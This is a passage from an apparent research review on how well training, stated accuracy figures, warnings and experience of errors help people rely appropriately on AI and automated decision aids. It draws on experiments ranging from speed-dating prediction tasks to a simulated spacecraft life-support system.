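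In another of the experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their judgments as well as the AI's. A test like this can't show whether people have learned when to overrule the tool, because they should hardly ever do so. The reanalysis also found a smaller discrimination loss among people who saw the AI's accuracy than among those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. Although the accuracy figure is the same for every review, it can help with discrimination, which here includes knowing when one's own answer is better. Someone who knows that the AI is usually right can overrule it only when she is surest.

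The framework treats each decision as a choice between two answers, so it suits checking a date better than checking a page of prose. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. The main analysis used a generous estimate, which can exaggerate how well anyone could have done, though Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious one led to the same conclusions. One also can't tell from a large discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

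### Logged checking

When a user accepts a correct summary of an agreement, her acceptance doesn't show whether she opened the agreement first. Evaluators can tell whether she was careful or lucky only if they have a record of her checking. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone who relies heavily on a language model and verifies little may be over-relying even when the usual measures look fine.

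Software can record much of how people check an AI tool's work. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a study of people writing essays with a chatbot, sorted their logged actions into exploring citations, reading, adding citations, writing and prompting. In simulated process-control plants, researchers score how many of the relevant parameters an operator inspects before accepting a diagnosis. Surveys are a weaker substitute. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counted people as verifiers if they reported cross-checking AI outputs with any outside source, whether they did so every time or once a month.

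Logs of ordinary use can show very little checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in the AI-written overview on only 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Most of these people were probably not doing work where a mistake would matter much, so the figure is weak evidence of how often office staff check. Still, it suggests that a trial may need a lot of data to detect a change.

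The average rate of checking recorded in logs can mislead. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered six questions with a chatbot and could also open sources that didn't come from the AI. Eighty-two people opened such sources on all six questions and 63 on none, so an average of three or four questions would describe few of them. If training raised the average, the employer would want to know whether some people who never checked had started to, or whether only those who already checked were checking more.

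A log also can't show what a person was thinking. An agreement can be open on screen while nobody is reading it, and the software doesn't record when someone checks an answer with a colleague. For the contracts team, the share of checks that go to amended agreements would be more informative than the total number of checks, which should fall for some staff anyway. If one agreement in ten has amendments, a team that has learned the failure pattern should spend far more than 10% of its checks on amended agreements, which is the share they would get if staff checked at random.

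### The quality of the finished work

Employers care most about whether fewer errors reach clients for the same effort, or the same number for less effort. Counting correct decisions is a poor measure of training because, when errors are rare, a user can score well without checking anything. In the example with ten wrong summaries, a user who accepts all 100 makes only 10 mistakes, compared with 12 for the untrained user and 9 for the discriminating user. Weighting each mistake by the time it loses corrects this problem, since accepting everything loses 600 minutes, more than any user in the table loses.

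People can also change how they decide without becoming more or less accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some got AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some got AI help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish sets that contain the theme from sets that don't. But people who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those without AI. People who knew more about the task tended to have a higher d′, but their knowledge didn't protect them from this shift. Each person did only twenty short puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work.

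With language models, it is often unclear what counts as a decision, since a reviewer may keep a summary's dates but rewrite its paragraph on liability. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives into the final version, and following up days or weeks later when the consequences take that long to appear. Surviving text is ambiguous, though, because an unchanged summary may have been checked line by line. Scoring each date, party and cap separately would take more work, but the results would be easier to interpret.

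### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. The review left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so studies in the wider field probably report over-reliance and under-reliance even less often.

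About half of the experiments used a pair of measures that require people to answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because the AI's influence can't be seen in them. The drawback is that everyone tested has to do the work before seeing the AI's output, unlike staff who use a summary tool to avoid reading the agreement.

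Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most studied single encounters with a system and tasks with one right answer. Their results may not hold for a contracts officer in her sixth month of using a tool that writes prose.

### What a convincing trial needs

Testing people properly is expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same difficulty for regulators in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Regulators must choose between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. But a trial that leaves out any of the following can easily show an effect the course didn't have, or miss one it did.

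The trial should include an untrained comparison group, because people improve with practice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ rose between the first ten puzzles and the last ten in every group, including the one that had no AI. If a course had been given in between, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made that improvement look like an effect of the course. People should be assigned to groups at random. Another group, given only a general warning that the tool makes mistakes, would show whether teaching the error rates adds anything.

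The test needs both right and wrong outputs, ideally in the proportions that staff see at work. If half the outputs in a test are wrong, people soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be on the job.

A delayed test can show whether the effect of the training lasts. In the trial by Steib and colleagues, students took a course on natural frequencies and had lost much of what they gained eight weeks later. Staff also keep using the tool after the training, and a long run of good summaries may undo what they learned.

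The test should use real work or a close copy of it, including the usual deadlines and difficulty of finding the source document. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting errors in controlled studies. An employer could do the same in live work by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the tool's outputs, provided that somebody removes the missed ones before the work reaches a client.

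The hardest requirement to arrange is enough errors per person. If the eight members of the contracts team receive two wrong summaries a day between them, each person receives one every four working days and needs about eight weeks to receive ten.

Even ten wrong outputs are too few to judge one person. The discriminating user's d′ was 0.78 higher than the untrained user's, but with ten wrong outputs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.5 to 2.1. Perfect scores are also a problem, because Z is infinite when H is 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. With that correction, catching ten errors out of ten instead of nine raises d′ by about 0.6, so one lucky guess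 can be mistaken for an effect of the training.

Averaging over many people reduces the noise. Suppose people's true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 and everyone takes the 100-summary test once. A trial would then need about a dozen people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.78, and nearly fifty in each to detect a rise half as large. A team of eight is too small to run that trial alone, so it would have to pool its results with those of other teams or rely on other people's experiments.

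## Does stating an accuracy figure change how far people rely on a system?

Stating an accuracy figure changes how often people follow a system, but usually not by much, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In the experiments, researchers show people a figure or a sentence of warning, let them make a few dozen decisions with the system's help, and record how much they trust it, how often they agree with it and how many decisions they get right. The researchers don't teach them where the system fails, as calibration training would. They also don't record whether people look for independent evidence, so the results can't show whether stating a figure changes how people check the system's work.

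Most of these studies used technology that is now outdated. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers mainly used classifiers, models that answer each case with a single label. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a simulated AI that also gave one-word answers. People may well react differently to the page of fluent prose that the contracts team gets from its summary tool.

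### A stated figure and twenty observed cases

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) is the largest study. In the first of its three experiments, 1,994 online workers guessed whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of forty cases, they read a profile, made a guess, saw a model's guess and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of daters, and the rest had no figure. Everyone saw the same forty predictions, so their quality couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

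People followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60% or 70%, or no figure at all. Within each of these two groups, the exact figure made almost no difference. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched from their own guess to the model's. Paying some of them ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

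Halfway through, each person saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. From then on, the stated figure explained only 1.4% of the variation. A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's score. People who had read 90% followed the model more than people who had read 60% if it had got all of the first twenty cases right, but not detectably more if it had got only 55% right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and people who had read the higher one still followed the model more even after it had done poorly. The model's score on the first twenty cases affected how much people followed it whichever figure they had read.

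Participants gave a lot of weight to only twenty cases. Sixteen right out of twenty fits a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so participants who saw that score could not conclude that a stated 60% or 90% was wrong. Yin and colleagues had measured the stated figures on 500 daters. But the first twenty summaries that a contracts officer checks come from her own work, so she is right to give them extra weight if the vendor tested the tool on other documents.

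*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a follow-up with the same task, added a confidence score to each of the model's predictions. Among participants whose model was right on 55% of the first twenty cases, those told it was 90% accurate agreed with it only about 3 percentage points more often than those told it was 60% accurate. Both groups saw the same predictions and confidence scores, so only the stated accuracy differed. High confidence scores made participants think the predictions were about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct, but had no reliable effect on how often participants followed them.

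### When a low figure raises trust

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, did not find the effect one would expect from stating a low accuracy figure. A low figure should make people rely on a system less than a high one does, and if it is low enough, less than they would with no figure at all. Lai and Tan asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each version of the experiment and 20 reviews per person. People working alone got 51.1% right, about what guessing would give. Those who saw the model's prediction got 61.9%, and those who were also told, truthfully, that the model was about 87% accurate got 74.6%.

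Telling people the model's true accuracy helped in this task because they had been ignoring the model even though it was much more accurate than they were. An employer whose staff reject good output from a reliable tool might also benefit from telling them how accurate it is.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50% for the same model. Reliance fell only slightly as the figure fell, and people who read "50%" still followed the model more than people who had no figure. Half of the reviews were genuine and half were fake, so a model with 50% accuracy would do no better than guessing, and that figure gave people no good reason to follow it more.

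The remedy they tried was to add that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", a frequency of the kind that helps people with probability problems. This lowered reliance by about 10%, to a level that didn't differ significantly from that of people with no figure. It cancelled the boost, but it didn't get people to disregard the model. Someone who ignored it completely would agree with it about half the time by chance. Judging from their accuracy, people who saw the bare prediction agreed with it roughly two times in three, and the "5 out of 10" group seems to have done much the same. (Ignoring the model would in fact have hurt them, but they had no way of knowing that.)

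In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), the size of a model's accuracy figure seemed not to affect how far people relied on it. In the study, 175 adults told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Some questions came with a model's recommendation, and some also came with short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question and its output for that question. The accuracy figures were real and ranged from 72% to 93%. Among people who watched the accuracy videos, the figure had no correlation with how often they followed the model.

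People who watched the video followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But people could often choose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more inclined to use the recommendation. The comparison between randomly assigned conditions is more reliable, though it combines all four videos. People who had to watch them followed the model 8 points more often on crowd questions than people who saw only the recommendation, and 3.7 points more often on animal questions, where the difference could be due to chance. Wrong recommendations made people much less accurate whether or not they saw videos. Unaided, people got 58.7% of the animal questions and 71.9% of the crowd questions right, and a wrong recommendation lowered their accuracy by about 36 points on each.

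These studies found different effects of stating an accuracy figure compared with giving none. Lai and Tan found that stating an accuracy of even 50% raised reliance. Yin and colleagues found that stating 60% or 70% had no effect on reliance, while stating 90% raised it. Vicente and Matute describe work by Kim and Song in which people facing an imaginary desert-survival problem became less willing to accept an AI's advice after reading either that it was 80% accurate or that it had a 20% error rate.

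People's assumptions before they see a figure may be part of the explanation. As with the announcement to the contracts team, the same figure can disappoint one person and reassure another, depending on what they expected. A trainer could check this by asking people to estimate the accuracy beforehand. Prior assumptions can't easily explain why a stated accuracy of 50% raised reliance in the hotel-review task, though, since hardly anyone expects a model to do worse than chance.

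### Easier to understand, but no better used

He, Buijsman and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining a system's stated accuracy more clearly helps people rely on it appropriately. In two studies, people predicted loan outcomes with advice from an AI, and the researchers explained its accuracy through analogies with something familiar. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little, and differences between individual users didn't change this. The researchers think this may be because people overestimated how well they could do the task themselves.

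Suresh and colleagues offer some evidence that numeracy matters. They tested everyone's knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those stronger in mathematics and logic handled wrong recommendations better when they had to watch the videos. The two groups did about equally well when they saw only the recommendation. The stronger group may have been able to use information that merely impressed the others. But the groups were small, with 31 and 33 people, and were picked out afterwards by test score, so the difference could also reflect something else about them.

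### Warnings instead of figures

Many employers don't have an error rate to announce, so they just warn staff that the tool makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute compared both approaches in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common, and everyone had to pass a practice round. They then classified 60 pictures with an AI recommendation above each one, followed by 25 without recommendations.

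The AI was wrong on ten of the sixty pictures. All ten had the same mix of colours, and nobody told the participants about this pattern. The table shows how often people misclassified pictures with that mix. Its figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
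| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online workers) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 online workers) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, an error rate seemed to protect people better than the equivalent accuracy figure, but the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference between the groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted pictures, by which time people without a figure had begun to follow the AI more. An advantage for error rates would fit much of the research on framing, in which people judge a treatment more favourably when they read about its 50% success rate than about its 50%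 failure rate. Earlier studies comparing error rates with accuracy figures conflict, however. By Vicente and Matute's account, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid, while Kim and Song found no difference. An employer loses nothing by saying "5% wrong" instead of "95% right", but shouldn't expect much from the change.

The most awkward result for calibration training is that the group with the most accurate view of the AI's error rate also followed the most wrong recommendations. After the task, Vicente and Matute asked people how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 16.7%. The group given no figure came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, compared with 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. People gave these estimates at the end, and may not have held the same view while they were working.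 Even so, knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough to protect them from following its errors.

The figure did not make people reject good advice. On pictures where the AI was right, all three groups made few errors and did not differ noticeably. The people who read "20% wrong" seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The task made this unusually easy, because anyone who looked carefully at the picture could see the right answer. A contracts officer, by contrast, has to open the agreement to see that a summary is wrong.

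The second experiment replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Warned participants made significantly fewer errors on cases the AI got wrong, both while using it and afterwards. The third experiment used the same warning, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly while using the AI. Combining the two experiments, weighted by size, gives an error rate of about 24% with the warning and 32% without, which suggests a modest benefit. But the third experiment was a planned replication, and it mostly failed to reproduce the benefit on this measure.

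The third experiment also had a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. They misclassified 4% of the pictures on which the AI misled the others. Following the AI therefore lowered unwarned people's accuracy on those pictures by about 31 points, and the warning reduced that loss by 3 points. The AI helped a little on another kind of picture, which people working alone found harder. Over all sixty pictures, though, people in the unaided group made about two errors each, while those in both assisted groups made about four.

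Vicente and Matute put more weight on the results after the AI was turned off, when the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had its help, while the warned group did not. They conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group, at 15%, fell between the other two, and it is unclear from the data which it was closer to. The similar result in the second experiment makes a protective effect plausible, but it is less certain than the paper's title implies.

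In the third experiment, about 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned said afterwards that they had noticed the AI's errors, and both groups estimated the error rate at around 20%. People who have already noticed the errors learn little from a general warning. Vicente and Matute suggest that reliable protection may need something more extensive or harder to miss.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, the group that wasn't given an accuracy figure had an average error rate of 29% on the misleading pictures, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Since nobody can score below zero, that spread suggests many people followed almost none of the wrong recommendations while some followed most of them. Giving everyone the same warning may be unnecessary for many people and too weak for those who rely on the system most.

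### Why would a figure work this way?

One explanation is that people treat a figure as an endorsement, responding more to the fact that somebody has tested the system and is willing to publish the result than to the number itself. This would account for the effect of "50%" in the hotel-review task. It also fits another of Lai and Tan's results, that people followed the model more when randomly highlighted words were presented as an explanation of its prediction. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, every kind of video was associated with greater reliance, including those about how the model worked.

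The endorsement account doesn't hold as a general rule, because Yin and colleagues found no boost from stated accuracies of 60% or 70%, and Kim and Song found a decrease. It probably applies most where people find the task hard and know nothing else about the system. If it does apply at work, staff may conclude from an hour's calibration training on a tool that management has vetted it, and remember the approval longer than the error rate.

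People may also treat an accuracy figure as a judgement of the whole system. In the speed-dating task, they seemed to divide models into good ones, with accuracy of 90% or more, and the rest. Vicente and Matute suggest that their participants considered 80% good enough. Someone who thinks this way becomes more or less willing to accept all of a system's answers, whether right or wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that stating the accuracy could correct a wrong belief about the AI in general, but that poor judgement of individual cases needs other remedies, such as better incentives or a design that makes people stop and think.

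Some evidence counts against this reading too. Lai and Tan found that people who were shown the model's 87% accuracy figure followed it significantly more when it was right than when it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction showed a non-significant difference in the same direction. Perhaps the people who saw the figure gave up their weakest guesses first.

The remaining explanation is that people don't know their own accuracy, so they can't compare it with the tool's. Suppose the contracts tool gets 95% of renewal dates right and its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. If the reviewer gets 90% right, then when the two disagree and one of them is correct, the tool is right about 68% of the time. If she gets 98% right, the tool is right only about 28% of the time. The same accuracy figure should therefore lead the less accurate reviewer to defer to the tool and the more accurate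 one to keep her own answer, but a reviewer can't tell from that figure alone which she should do.

The speed-dating experiments fit this account fairly well. In the first, only 3.4% of people were as accurate as the model on the first twenty cases, yet people kept their own answer in a large share of disagreements. After seeing their own score and the model's, all ten groups agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw that it scored 80%. If people had been comparing the model's score with what they had read, those groups should have lost trust. Yin and colleagues think they were comparing it with their own score instead. In the second experiment, however, a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored only 55%, and people who had done even worse did not increase their trust in it.

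People may not generally overrate themselves in the way He and colleagues suspect their participants did. In the hotel-review study, about 42% of people estimated their own score correctly, 40% guessed too low and only 18% guessed too high. This variation makes it hard to predict whether announcing the tool's accuracy will lead a particular person to rely on it more or less, and it is a reason to measure people's own accuracy instead of urging them to be modest.

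To do so, Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions unaided before they start using the model. Each member of the contracts team could extract the dates and parties from twenty agreements by hand, and a colleague could score the results against the same key used to score the tool. These experiments have not shown that this works by itself. The feedback screen gave people their own score and the model's together, so the increase in trust could have come from either.

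## Does meeting the errors in practice work better than being told about them?

People who have encountered an automated system's errors in practice check its work more than people who have only heard that it can fail. But they become careful mainly about the kind of error they encountered, and only if they find out it was an error. The best evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his group at the Berlin Institute of Technology published between 2006 and 2012. Unlike the researchers who tested accuracy figures, the group recorded what evidence people looked at before they accepted an answer.

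The researchers in these experiments didn't teach participants the system's error rate. They warned everyone that the system could fail, and in the later experiments added that its reliability was high but not perfect. The results show what practice adds to a general warning, but not whether the warning itself helped, since every group received one, or whether practice works better than teaching people the rate.

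### The simulated spacecraft

The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within a target range, and need no help until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. In most versions, the aid also lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The participant sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to work and leaves the fault in place if the diagnosis was wrong.

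Participants could check a diagnosis against raw data, such as tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer's log showed which ones they had opened. They had two small jobs to do at the same time, including writing down a reading every minute, which gave them a reason to skip a check.

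For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the participant opened before sending the repair order. Someone who opens three of four scores 0.75, and someone who accepts the diagnosis unchecked scores zero. Participants spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before they saw the aid, so a low score was probably not due to ignorance of how to check.

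### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

In the first of these experiments, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) gave some participants false diagnoses during training and told the rest only that failures might occur. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report that those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the system any more often when the aid reported nothing, because they still trusted it to report every fault. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, cite another experiment, which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, where meeting failures in training also led people to check more.

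Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the opposite case, in which the aid's diagnoses are right but it fails to notice some faults. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised with it for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid caught all ten for half of the students and missed two for the others. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

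The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| What students did in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18.2% |
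| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were tiny (18.2% is two people out of eleven), but a gap as large as the one at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap had gone by the second miss. By then, the students who had only been warned had met one real miss, which seems to have had the same effect on them as two misses in training had on the others. The training may therefore have prevented no more than one error per student. That can still matter a lot to an employer, because the first error then happens in a practice session and not in a client's contract.

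Meeting missed faults did not change how students treated diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Students who rejected it had already been checking more on the first nine faults, where they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

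Bahner and colleagues see this as a good sign, because the students distinguished between two functions of one machine, which Lee and See called high specificity. But it makes training harder, because trainees have to meet every kind of error that matters. If the same holds for the contracts team, someone misled by a wrong renewal date will start checking dates, but won't necessarily start looking for clauses that the summary left out.

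The training may have taught students to monitor the system better, as well as to doubt the aid. Students whose aid missed two faults had to notice those faults themselves, so they got extra practice at watching the system without an alarm. The experiment can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of learning that the aid sometimes misses things.

### One failure at the start

Reichenbach and colleagues asked how long the effect of a failure lasts. They trained 88 students, accepted only those who could diagnose faults by hand, and told all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then got either five or twenty diagnoses right before giving another wrong one, at which point the simulation stopped. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch later published the same experiment together with an earlier one in *Human Performance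 Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no early failure | Followed it, one early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who experienced a single early failure of the aid made far fewer commission errors. In the groups that worked with the aid for longer, these students also opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not experienced an early failure.

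Their trust fell sharply after the early failure, then rose again over about twenty correct diagnoses, although it stayed below that of the group without the failure. Their checking didn't decline as their trust returned, so an employer who tracked only trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

It is less certain whether the protection against errors lasted. The combined result rests on only eleven errors, and most of the difference comes from students who saw five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw twenty, three people who had no early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, as did two who had one. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit had faded. The longest sessions lasted two hours, whereas a contracts officer may go for weeks without noticing an error.

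Manzey and colleagues explain the results by two opposing processes. Each correct answer builds trust and makes the next check seem less necessary, and skipping a check on a reliable system usually has no bad consequences, which encourages more skipping. Failures lower trust and encourage checking, and their effect is stronger. The trust ratings fit this account well, but the checking fits only half of it, because students without an early failure didn't check noticeably less as correct diagnoses accumulated. That kind of carelessness may take longer than two hours to develop.

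### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Getting people to open the evidence isn't enough to make them catch the error. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' two 2012 experiments, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and opened, on average, 93.5% of the readings they needed. But 18 of them followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. The fault wasn't hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

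The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the data did not fit the diagnosis. Those who followed the aid spent as little time as they had when the aid was right. They seem to have kept checking the readings without paying attention to what they saw.

The experiment with 88 students tested this explanation. Right after each student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. Four had opened all of them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

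A contracts officer could do the same by opening the agreement, skimming it and seeing the date the summary led her to expect. Training that only tells staff to open more agreements could lead to more checks but still leave many errors uncaught, so a practice session should also test whether staff find the error.

Each check took the students a few clicks, but they still skipped more of them when a check was complicated. In the 2012 experiment, they completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Reading a ninety-page agreement takes far more effort than checking either kind of fault. Checking didn't lead these students to reject good advice, though. When the aid was right, they diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working alone.

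### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey himself wrote with Raja Parasuraman. The review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. According to its abstract, simple practice cannot overcome complacency, which affects experts as well as beginners and arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

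The conflict is smaller if "prevent" is taken literally. In the experiment with 88 students, one early failure cut the rate of commission errors by more than three-quarters but didn't eliminate them. In the experiment with missed faults, two of the eleven students still overlooked the first miss after training. Two years after the review, Manzey and colleagues cited it in support of their recommendation to consider practical experience of failures when designing training. The verdict is best read as a warning that no course will eliminate automation bias, which leaves room for courses to reduce it.

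The effect of practice also depends on whether the system fails during it. Practice with a system that always works gives people good reason to trust it, so it can't be expected to make them check more. Only practice that includes failures lowers that trust. A conclusion about practice in general therefore doesn't show whether practice with failures is worthwhile.

An experiment by Skitka shows that warning people about a tool's errors can have little effect. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the monitor could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18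 among students without one. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

These students underrated the monitor, estimating afterwards that it was about 82% reliable when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed it, even though they knew it was fallible, believed it failed more often than it did, and had perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen. But students with the monitor responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so ignoring it would also have been a mistake.

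The kind of error that training reduces seems to depend on the errors trainees encounter during it. Writers on automation often say that training reduces commission errors but not omission errors. This claim probably comes from the second study in the same report by Skitka, which compared individuals with two-person crews and also varied their training and whether they were prompted to verify the system's directives. If so, it is based on one form of training in flight automation research and shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Bahner and colleagues found the reverse, with fewer omission errors and no change in commission errors, because their trainees had seen the system miss faults.

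### Why feedback is necessary

Participants in the spacecraft simulation got feedback on their mistakes, which office workers rarely do. If they accepted a wrong diagnosis, the fault was still there a minute later, and if they overlooked a fault the tool had missed in training, the experimenter told them. Someone who accepts a wrong contract summary gets no such warning and may never learn that it was wrong.

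Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when that information is missing. Participants answered thirty two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. Each then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and could change the answer after each conversation. Participants did not know that the researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims, though the instructions did include a general warning that the chatbot might not always be correct.

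In the third of their four experiments, with 420 students, the chatbot argued for either the right answer or the wrong answer on all of each student's first four questions. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot argued against that answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

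| What students got | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed the chatbot much less if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment, whose last question was one students felt unsure about, gave the same result. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 90% of the students who disagreed with it, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%.

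Students in that earlier experiment noticed some difference between the chatbots but didn't act on it. On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor had said incorrect things, they rated the chatbot that was always wrong 4.0 on average and the one that was always right 3.0. Even feedback had limits when people knew little about the question. In a matching experiment with feedback, the chatbot still persuaded 61% of students after four wrong answers in a row.

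The 67% in the table shows a risk of giving feedback. These students had correctly learned that the chatbot had been right every time, and they were then more likely to abandon a correct answer than students who had learned nothing about its record. Feedback taught them how accurate the chatbot had been on average, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. If a tool has a 2% error rate, almost all the feedback on it will be positive, so a practice session that happens to contain no errors could make staff more likely to accept the first one they meet.

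People also began by trusting the chatbot. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model and gave everyone feedback, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. By the last question, it persuaded 90% of those who had seen it be right every time and 55% of those who had seen it be right half the time. Feedback on a tool's errors can therefore change users' trust more than feedback on its successes, because most users already assume the tool is right.

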